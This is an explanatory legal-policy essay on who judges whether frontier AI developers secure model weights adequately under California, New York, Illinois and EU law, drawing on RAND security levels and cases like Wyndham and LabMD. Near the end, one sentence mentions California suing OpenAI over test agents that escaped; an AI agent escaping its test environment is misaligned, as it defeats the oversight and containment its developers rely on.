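# Who judges whether a frontier AI developer's security is adequate: auditors, attorneys general and the EU AI Office

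## The security duties and the bodies that must interpret them

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A finished model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying its weights takes only a file transfer. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove the safeguards its developer built in, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

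Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written short, general duties to secure frontier AI models. None of the texts specifies which attackers the security must withstand, although defences that stop a lone criminal may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service. Somebody other than the legislature therefore has to decide what level of security is adequate.

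Lawmakers have turned to three kinds of evaluator to judge whether a developer's security is adequate. An independent auditor is an outside party that examines a developer and signs an opinion on whether it met stated criteria. California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue a company for a civil penalty, which is money a court orders it to pay the state without a criminal conviction. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. An auditor can only report a failure, while an attorney general has to persuade a court that one occurred. The Commission can find a failure itself and impose a fine, which the company can challenge in the EU's courts.

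### What the texts require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to naming an attacker. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. These protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks" of the model, including those from advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors. The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who combines several methods of attack, such as hacking, physical entry and deception, typically to gain lasting access to an organization's systems and take information out.

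With that phrase in the law, a developer could not have defended its security by showing that it keeps out amateurs, but little else would have been settled. A well-funded criminal gang and the world's best intelligence service both arguably fit the definition. The drafters also treated these adversaries as a risk for the developer to weigh, without requiring protections that defeat them. Because the protections only had to be reasonable, a developer could have argued that stopping a determined state costs more than any company can reasonably spend.

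The California Legislature offered some guidance in its bill, which required developers to consider industry best practices and the advice of standard-setting bodies. The bill also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models. This comparison can show that one developer is behind its peers, but not that the whole industry is too vulnerable to theft.

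Newsom signed the following year's bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison of the two bills by a Washington policy group, lists the security protections required before training and the annual audits among the provisions that lawmakers dropped.

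SB 53's security item does not use the words "reasonable" or "adequate". Read literally, it requires a developer to describe its security and then do what it described. Someone must still decide what a compliant description contains, because the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. For example, the statement "We use passwords" describes an approach to cybersecurity. An attorney general could argue that it is not enough, because the statute defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and practices that mitigate none of those risks do not qualify. A court would not have to accept that argument, and a developer would answer that legislators considered a duty of reasonable security in 2024 and left it out of SB 53 in 2025.

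The word "unreleased" also needs interpreting, because SB 53 defines what it means to deploy a model but not what it means to release weights. Customers use most leading models through an online service, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The natural reading is that these weights are unreleased, since nobody outside the company has received them, but a company could argue that a model on sale to the public has been released.

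New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version sent to her had banned the deployment of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text and replaced it with a framework duty. Lawmakers thus removed the vague duty without specifying a level of security in its place.

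New York's security item repeats California's word for word, but the sentence introducing it is a little stronger. It requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer handles each subject, which would make the password answer harder to defend. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations under the act. The New York State Senate expressly allowed that office to consider further reporting and publication requirements. It is doubtful that the office could set a minimum level of security, because regulations have to implement the statute and the statute requires a description.

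The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a framework that covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". It adds an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's framework section. That section includes the duty to follow one's own framework, so the auditor will have to compare the company's actual security with its published framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's security standards are high enough.

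The EU's duty concerns the security itself. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act uses this category for the most capable general-purpose models. *Recital 115*, a part of the act's explanatory preamble that the European Commission reproduces online, says providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and model theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets by measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", but does not set a level of protection or specify how capable a thief providers must expect. Recitals guide interpretation but are not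 binding by themselves.

SB 1047 and the AI Act therefore require reasonable or adequate security without specifying how much is enough, whereas the three state statutes require developers to make disclosures and keep their promises. If a developer promises modest security and delivers it, the AI Office can still find that security inadequate. California's attorney general would first have to show that the promise fell short of what the statute demands, or that the developer misled the public about it.

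### Rules, standards and who makes the law

These legislatures had to choose between what lawyers call a rule, which fixes in advance what people must do (drive no faster than 55 miles an hour), and a standard, which leaves the content to whoever applies it afterwards (do not drive at an excessive speed). *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, draws this distinction and compares the costs of the two. Writing a good rule takes research, which the lawmaker does once. A standard saves the lawmaker that work, but every later judge has to do it, and so does every company that wants to know beforehand how the judge will decide. Rules therefore cost less overall when the same situation comes up thousands of times, while standards usually cost less for rare and varied situations.

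Frontier security seems to suit a standard by that reasoning, because only a few companies fall under these laws, their systems differ, and the technology changes quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends the states' emphasis on transparency by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. If legislators had written a list of required controls into SB 1047 in 2024, they might well be amending it now.

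But a standard is less attractive for weight theft, for two reasons. Strong security takes years to build, so a developer needs to know the target long before anyone judges whether it has complied. And judges often give a standard its content only after something has gone wrong. A court that finds, a year after a theft, that the security was unreasonable can punish the developer and warn others, but it can't undo the theft. The best argument for auditors and for a supervisor such as the AI Office is that both can apply a standard before any theft occurs.

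Whoever applies a standard also partly makes the law. In American negligence law, for example, the Supreme Court twice changed what reasonable care required of drivers at railroad crossings, with no change in legislation between the two decisions. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that a driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was near had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the Court that getting out was often futile and sometimes dangerous, and returned the question of reasonable care to juries.

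The first ruling by an official or a court on whether a frontier developer's security was adequate will imply which attacker the developer should have stopped, and other developers will plan accordingly. Informal decisions have the same effect on a smaller scale. If an attorney general settles a case on condition that the company adopts certain controls, or an auditor signs off on a company that lacks them, competitors learn something about what security counts as adequate.

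### How far apart two readings can lie

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should be likely to stop, and gives rough figures for the attackers' staff, time and money so that readers can compare them.

| Level | Attackers the security should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
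|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organizations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

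The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the top row of the table to the bottom. One lawyer might take "adequate" to mean the security of a competently run software company, perhaps SL2. Another might take it to mean security against the states most likely to want the weights, which is SL4 or SL5. Both could quote the AI Act in support, but their readings would require different buildings, hardware, hiring practices and limits on what researchers may do at their desks. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

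SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats narrows the range somewhat by making SL1 and SL2 very hard to defend. But ten experienced professionals with a million dollars plausibly have the "significant resources" in the bill's definition. An auditor could therefore have settled on SL3 while the attorney general argued for SL5, and a court could not have determined from the text which of them was right.

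Both SB 1047 and Recital 115 also tie the required protection to the risks involved, so security that is adequate for this year's model may be inadequate for next year's. Neither text specifies how dangerous a model must be before it needs the next level of security. RAND's figures date from 2024 and count human attackers. As AI agents do more of the work of breaking into systems, an attack that once needed ten people needs fewer, and anyone who judges security by these figures will underestimate what attackers can do on a given budget.

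### The five steps of judging

Judging a developer's security under any of these laws takes five steps, and choosing a level is only the start.

1. Choose the attacker and the test. Someone has to settle whom the security should stop, and what evidence would show that it does. The state laws leave the first move to the developer, who writes the framework. So does the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that providers may follow to show compliance: each provider states a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security is meant to stop.
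2. Get facts about the developer. The judge needs to know where the weights are, who can reach them, and what happened when somebody last tried to break in. Published frameworks will often be thinnest here, because all three state laws let a developer redact what it must to protect its cybersecurity.
3. Get facts about attackers. A wall is high enough only in relation to a climber. Intelligence agencies and specialist security firms hold much of what anyone knows about the most capable groups, and none of the five security provisions gives a judge the right to see it.
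4. Find people able to assess both. Illinois requires its auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The act does not mention expertise in information security, which is a different profession.
5. Decide and enforce. Someone must turn the findings into a verdict that the developer cannot ignore.

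Weakness at one step limits every later step. A skilled team with full access to a developer's systems but no knowledge of current attackers can list the controls it finds but cannot say whether they would hold. An attorney general with excellent intelligence about attackers but only a redacted framework cannot see enough of the controls to assess them. Even a body with good information about both can reach the wrong verdict if it started by defining adequate security as having the usual certificates.

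### Who holds which power in December 2026

Only two of the bodies, California's attorney general and the European Commission, can act on these duties today. The attorney general has been able to enforce SB 53 since 1 January 2026, when the framework duty began to apply (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine began only on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The "Digital Omnibus" (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. Wilson Sonsini found that the amendment did not change the August start of enforcement, and the firm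 still lists cybersecurity among the duties that providers should review.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's act on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its substantive duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Those later duties include the yearly audit and the framework, which contains the security item.

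| Body | Law | Power over security | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors in California | SB 1047 | Would have audited compliance every year | Never existed; Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| California attorney general | SB 53 | Can sue over missing or non-compliant frameworks, broken frameworks and misleading statements | In force since 1 January 2026 |
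| New York attorney general | RAISE Act, as amended | Can sue on similar grounds | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Office within New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act, as amended | Can issue regulations and receive reports | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois attorney general | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Can sue on similar grounds, and over a missing audit | Act takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 |
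| Independent auditors in Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Report yearly on compliance | Begins 1 January 2028 |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Can demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |

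## How "reasonable" and "adequate" security become a test

Whichever body acts first will need a benchmark for judging a developer's security. It could use the developer's own promises, common industry practice, a published list of security controls, the ability to withstand a named attacker, or a comparison between the cost of more protection and the harm it would prevent. These benchmarks can produce opposite verdicts. For example, a developer can keep every promise, match its competitors and hold the usual certificates, yet still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

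### Promises, custom and checklists

SB 53 mainly holds developers to their own promises, which are the easiest benchmark to apply. The attorney general compares the developer's framework with what the company actually does. The developer can hardly claim that it didn't know the standard, since it wrote the framework. But a company that promises little is hard to fault, and one that promises more than its competitors takes on extra legal risk, so lawyers have a reason to keep the wording loose.

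*Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, a federal appeals court opinion (Ambro, 2015), describes a privacy policy in which the hotel company Wyndham said it made "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect customers' data. A judge cannot enforce those words without first deciding what is reasonable. The policy also mentioned encryption and firewalls, and an investigator can check whether a company uses them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that Wyndham had failed to use them as promised.

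Industry custom is a more demanding benchmark for a company that lags behind its competitors. It is also fair in one respect, because a developer can't easily plead cost if every other developer can afford the control it lacks. Custom is a poor benchmark when the whole industry is lax, a problem American courts dealt with long ago in a case about tugboats.

In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) describes two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, that were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928 when a gale rose off New Jersey. The last barge behind each tug sank. The trial judge blamed the tugs as well as the barges, because working radio receivers would have brought weather warnings in time for the tugs to take shelter. The crews had private sets, but none of them worked. Only one company on that coast supplied radios to its tugs as a general practice,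 so the tug owner could point out that most of its competitors did not supply them either.

Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what is required (Whitney's teaching abridgement of *The T.J. Hooper*). A judge who follows that reasoning could find every frontier developer's security unreasonable.

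Hand did not need to go so far to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no settled custom. Hand wrote that a court could at least say that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". This narrower point may matter more for frontier AI. If one developer arranges its data centres so that nobody can quickly copy out a file as large as a model's weights, a court could treat that as evidence that the others should have done so too. Unfortunately, this may also lead developers to prefer that none of them goes first.

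Hand's ruling concerned radio sets, which by 1932 were reasonably reliable and cheap enough for a tug owner to buy. A court could not use the same argument to demand a defence that nobody has built, and RAND's 2024 report put SL5 in that category.

With a published list of controls, someone can judge a company's security without studying the industry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, publishes a large catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can hire an accredited firm to certify that they meet it. Specialists wrote both documents, so a lawyer who could not design a secure network can still ask whether a company has each item, and the company knows beforehand what the lawyer will ask.

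A security control can be present and still fail, and neither NIST's catalogue of controls nor ISO 27001 specifies how much protection a particular asset needs. NIST sorts its controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but someone still has to choose the baseline. Under ISO 27001, the company assesses its own risks and decides which to accept, so a developer could hold a valid certificate after documenting its decision to accept the risk of theft by a foreign state.

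### Naming the attacker

The statutes leave out which attacker a developer's security must stop, and naming one makes that security easier to test. If the benchmark is SL3, for example, a judge can test it fairly directly by having the developer hire ten experienced professionals, give them several months and $1 million, and see whether they reach the weights.

Such tests are better at exposing weak security than at confirming strong security. The developer has failed if the hired team gets in, but a team that is kept out may have been unlucky or mediocre rather than stopped by good security. The tests also become impossible at the top of the scale, since nobody can hire a team as large and well funded as a leading intelligence service. Anyone judging SL4 or SL5 security therefore has to rely on partial evidence from smaller tests, the design of the system, and what is known about how such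 services work.

Somebody must also choose which attacker the developer should be able to defend against, and the scale provides no reason to pick one level over another. Anyone who thinks a developer's Security Goal under the EU's Code of Practice is too low needs an argument for a higher level, and the obvious one is that the extra protection is worth its cost.

### Weighing cost against risk

Hand also wrote the best-known formula for that comparison. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), the court had to decide whether the attendant's absence made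 the barge's owner partly responsible for the loss.

Hand answered with three quantities. *P* is the probability that the barge breaks away, *L* is the injury that results if it does, and *B* is the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* multiplied by *L*, so a person must take a precaution when its burden is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Hand put no figures into the formula and concluded that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

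Most security controls lower the chance of a theft without removing it, so for them *P* has to be the reduction in probability. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a control costs a developer $150 million a year and that a theft of the weights would cause $10 billion of harm. The developer must adopt the control if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 3 percentage points, which prevents an expected $300 million of harm a year, but may leave it out if the cut is only 1 point, which prevents $100 million. The threshold is 1.5 points, where the expected harm prevented equals the cost of the control.

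| Harm from a theft (invented) | Cut in yearly chance of theft (invented) | Expected harm prevented each year | Verdict on a $150 million control |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 points | $300 million | Required |
| $10 billion | 1 point | $100 million | Not required |
| $50 billion | 1 point | $500 million | Required |
| $3 billion | 3 points | $90 million | Not required |

Nobody can measure that probability well enough to distinguish a 3-point reduction from a 1-point reduction. With five developers, a control that cuts the annual chance of theft at each by 3 percentage points would prevent about one theft every seven years, while a 1-point cut would prevent one every twenty years. Detecting that difference would take many decades of records, and the models, the attackers and the control itself would have changed long before then.

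An expert can instead estimate the chance that a given group of attackers makes a serious attempt in a given year and multiply it by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose testing suggests that the control would lower a foreign intelligence service's chance of success from 40 percent to 10 percent. If the service makes a serious attempt about once in ten years, the control cuts the yearly risk of theft by 3 points and the developer must adopt it. If the service tries once in thirty years, the cut is only 1 point and the developer doesn't have to. The developer's engineers can give useful evidence about the chance of success, but intelligence agencies would have to estimate how often a foreign service will try, and their estimate would be a rough guess too.

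The size of the loss is just as uncertain. The developer loses some of its lead over competitors, but negligence law mainly covers harm to other people, which depends on who takes the model and what they do with it. In the table, a judge who thinks a theft would cause $50 billion of harm will require the control even on the lower estimate of its effect.

Applying the formula to one control at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose there are two ways to steal the weights and two controls, each of which blocks one of them for $150 million a year. Either control alone cuts the risk by only 1 point, because thieves switch to the other route, so it prevents $100 million of harm, which is less than it costs. Together, the controls cut the risk by 5 points and prevent $500 million of harm for $300 million. A judge would do better to compare whole levels of security than individual controls,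 so the cost-risk test works best in combination with a named attacker.

Despite these problems, the formula at least makes the parties state what they disagree about. A developer that calls a control unnecessary has to say whether it thinks the control is too expensive, the attack too unlikely or the harm too small. But the result depends heavily on estimates that the judge must get from somebody else, and the developer usually has the most detailed ones.

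### A minimum for consumer data

American officials have faced the same kind of gap before. Laws have long required companies to protect the personal information they hold, in terms as open to interpretation as those of the frontier AI laws. California, for instance, requires "reasonable security procedures and practices".

In February 2016 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, offered a definition of reasonable security. Since 2012 companies and public agencies had been required to report any breach affecting more than 500 Californians to the attorney general. The California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016) analysed the 657 breaches reported over four years, which exposed more than 49 million records. Where attackers had exploited a software vulnerability, a fix had nearly always been available for over a year.

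Harris recommended a list of 20 controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit. The controls include keeping an inventory of devices and software, limiting administrators' privileges, fixing known vulnerabilities and monitoring accounts. The report called the list a minimum and said that failing to implement every control relevant to an organization "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*, called this a striking effort to "regulate-by-report".

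The definition had little formal force, since the document opened with a notice that it was neither legal advice nor state policy. But it gave companies warning of how the office that might sue them interpreted "reasonable". An attorney general could give similar warning about frontier security by publishing a report, without waiting for the legislature.

A similar list of minimum controls for protecting model weights would be much harder to write. Harris had hundreds of breaches to learn from, which showed that ordinary measures would have prevented many of them. There is no comparable record of thefts of model weights. The 2016 report also acknowledged that the CIS controls would not prevent every attack and presented them as protection against common breaches. A developer that lacks them is probably negligent, but having them all is weak evidence that it could keep out a determined state.

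### Fair notice in *Wyndham*

Without a published rule, a company may object that it could not have known what the law required. Wyndham made that argument when the FTC sued it over three hacks of its systems in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers took payment card details from over 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. It sued under a 1914 statute that does not mention computers, which Congress extended in 1938 to cover "unfair" business practices.

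The FTC alleged that the hotels stored card details in readable text, that at least one system used "micros", the name of its developer, as both username and password, and that the network had no firewall at critical points. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the FTC had never told companies which specific practices they needed.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, refused. Ambro wrote for the court that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. It is not entitled to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls". The statute requires a comparison of costs and benefits, close to Hand's formula, that includes the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security and the cost of stronger security. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's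 security failed this comparison. It decided only that the company could have foreseen that a court might find that it did, certainly after hackers had got in twice.

A frontier developer that protected its weights with a default password would therefore get little sympathy if it complained that the law was vague. The ruling is less helpful for the more likely dispute, where a developer has spent heavily on stopping criminals and the government thinks it should have stopped a state. Wyndham's alleged failures fell below any plausible minimum, whereas SL3 security might be a close call. The court said that companies must live with close calls, but it did not have to decide one.

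Ambro also relied on a 2007 FTC guidebook, which advised against many of the practices in the complaint. The guidebook did not require any particular practice, but the court thought it could have helped Wyndham see the danger. Official guidance on securing model weights would make later enforcement easier in the same way.

### A vague order in *LabMD*

Winning a case against a company still leaves the question of what the company must do next. LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, somebody installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for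 the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the weak security had been unlawful, but objected that the order held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without requiring it to do or stop doing anything specific (Tjoflat, 2018, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*).

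Tjoflat illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical later hearing in which the FTC accuses LabMD of violating the order because its programme lacks some measure, *x*. An expert for LabMD testifies that a reasonable programme does not need *x*, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC testifies that it does. Because the order does not mention *x*, the judge has no basis for preferring either expert, and the FTC cannot prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence the law requires. If the judge orders *x* anyway, the FTC can return to ask for *y* and then *z*, until the court is managing the company's security.

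The law firm Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data security orders had similar wording, so the ruling put them in doubt. But Tjoflat was interpreting a federal statute, and the decision does not bind California's courts or the European Commission. It also concerns orders about future conduct. In an ordinary trial about past conduct, judges and juries routinely choose between rival experts, and the government usually has to show only that its version is more likely than not.

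Still, anyone who wants a frontier developer to improve its security, and not merely pay for a past failure, will run into the problem Tjoflat described. An order to "secure the weights adequately" would leave the parties arguing again over what "adequately" means. An enforceable order would have to be concrete. It might require two named employees to approve every transfer of weights, or limit how much data can leave the data centre in a day. Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorized programs might have survived. Whoever drafts such an order for a frontier developer needs to know which controls matter, and a badly drafted order could keep requiring a measure that attackers have already learned to avoid.

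### Settlements as precedent

Wyndham and LabMD were unusual in fighting the FTC. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) counted more than 170 FTC privacy complaints, nearly all of which the agency had settled or dropped. Only one had produced a judicial opinion. Companies settled because fighting was expensive, while settling let them avoid admitting wrongdoing and usually involved no fine. In return, they accepted obligations such as regular outside assessments, often for up to 20 years.

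Law professors Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's settlements work much like common law, which judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes its complaints and orders, and companies' lawyers study them for hints about what it will punish next. Solove and Hartzog found that general standards became so specific over time that they resembled rules. State attorneys general also settle cases jointly, and *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman, 2021) examines those multistate actions as a form of national policymaking.

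The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* disputes the comparison, arguing that the FTC's procedure differs so much from ordinary litigation that the resulting law probably differs from what courts would have produced. That seems right up to a point, since nobody argues the other side of a settlement before a neutral judge. Writing for the court in *Wyndham*, Ambro agreed with the company that settlement orders, which contain no admission of liability and mostly list future duties, were "of little use" for working out what the statute specifically required. He thought the accompanying complaints were more helpful because they at least described practices that the FTC considered unlawful.

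Settlements also tend to come from easy cases. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff "wouldn't bring a close case". He said the agency would leave a company alone if the company could argue that its security was within the bounds of reason. A hundred such settlements may therefore describe the minimum in detail but leave companies to guess how much more they need. Most frontier developers can probably afford the basics, so for them the important question is how much more is required.

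### Few visible thefts, few precedents

The record on consumer data grew because breaches are common and hard to hide. California alone received an average of more than three breach reports a week between 2012 and 2015. Victims also notice when criminals use their information. According to the FTC's complaint, Wyndham learned of the second intrusion only after customers complained about fraudulent charges, and of the third after a credit card company passed on similar complaints.

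Stolen weights produce no such complaints, because the developer still has its own copy and no one finds a fraudulent charge on a bank statement. A criminal might reveal the theft by selling or publishing the model, but an intelligence service has good reason to keep the theft secret and run the model on its own machines. If the developer's monitoring misses the copying, the attorney general may never learn that there is a case to bring.

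There are also very few companies to sue. The FTC needed more than 15 years and over 170 complaints, against businesses of every kind, to build the record that Solove and Hartzog describe. Even if each of the handful of frontier developers suffered a theft, there might be too few cases to show what counts as adequate security. By the time a second case arrived, the model in the first might no longer be worth stealing.

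Security failures short of weight theft are more common and can supply some precedents. An intruder may enter a developer's network without reaching the weights, or an employee may copy files without permission, and California has already sued OpenAI over test agents that escaped. Such cases can establish that particular lapses are unreasonable, but they are weaker evidence of whether the security around the weights would stop a capable nation-state.

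Auditors can judge a developer's security without waiting for a theft. If they audited five developers every year, they would probably produce more judgments in one year than the courts will in a decade. Those judgments can guide other companies only if someone publishes the reasoning, including which attacker the auditor had in mind. Developers will want to keep much of that secret for fear of helping thieves.

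## The independent audits that SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have had independent auditors judge developers' security every year, starting in 2026. Because Newsom vetoed it, no auditor has yet decided what "reasonable" security means under a frontier AI law. But the bill's final text sets out the audit in some detail, and Illinois lawmakers later reused parts of it almost word for word.

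### How the audit would have worked

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to retain a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid the fees, though the text doesn't mention them. The audit would have covered compliance with all of section 22603, which contains most of the developer's duties, including cybersecurity, the ability to shut a model down, testing for dangerous capabilities, and a written safety and security protocol.

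The auditor would have had a right to unredacted materials "as necessary" for the work, including the full protocol and probably documents such as network plans and access logs. It is less clear that "materials" included access to people and machines, so an auditor who wanted to interview engineers or hire a team to attempt a break-in might have had to negotiate for permission.

SB 1047 would have required the auditor's report to assess in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply, identify any instances of noncompliance, and recommend improvements. The report would also have had to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company had given real authority to the senior staff responsible for compliance. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report to certify its results.

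SB 1047 would have required the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send the same copy to the attorney general. The developer could have redacted only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. It would have had to give the attorney general access to the unredacted report on request. California's public records law would not have applied to the unredacted report, so a journalist or a competitor could not have obtained it from the state.

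A developer could easily have justified redacting the findings most relevant to the theft of model weights, such as which routes into its network were still open. The attorney general might therefore have learned a great deal from the audits, and other developers very little.

### Rules and penalties

California's Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for the audits by 1 January 2027 and issued new ones each year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The board would have included one seat each for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, an AI safety expert and a member of the AI industry. The first audits would have taken place up to a year before the first rules were issued, and in the meantime the bill required auditors only to follow "best practices for auditors".

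The agency would also have had to publish guidance by the same date, including "more specific components of" the developer's duties. This was the obvious place to say which attackers a developer must be able to stop. But developers would only have had to consider the guidance, so a company could have read it, explained why it disagreed and not followed it.

The attorney general could have sued a developer for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A theft of weights through poor security would arguably have qualified. A developer that skipped its audit would probably have faced only a court order to hire an auditor, though that order would have been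 specific enough to avoid the problem in *LabMD*.

Auditors would have faced smaller penalties, but the clause setting them was badly drafted. Paragraph (7) of the audit provisions prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the penalty clause cites paragraph (6), which requires the developer to publish the report. The error might not have mattered much, because the clause also covers auditors who intentionally or recklessly break the other audit provisions. The clause caps penalties at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, but it ties the first figure to a section about companies that rent out computing power. A court would have had to decide whether the $50,000 cap applied to auditors.

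Neither provision would have penalized an auditor who was merely careless. If an auditor had missed an unprotected route to the model weights through ordinary incompetence, the attorney general could have taken action against the developer but would have had little recourse against the auditor.

### From a certificate to a report

The audit requirement was originally much stronger. *SB 1047* (2024), a June staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, set out amendments that would have required audits from 2028. Before using a covered model or offering it to the public, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor.

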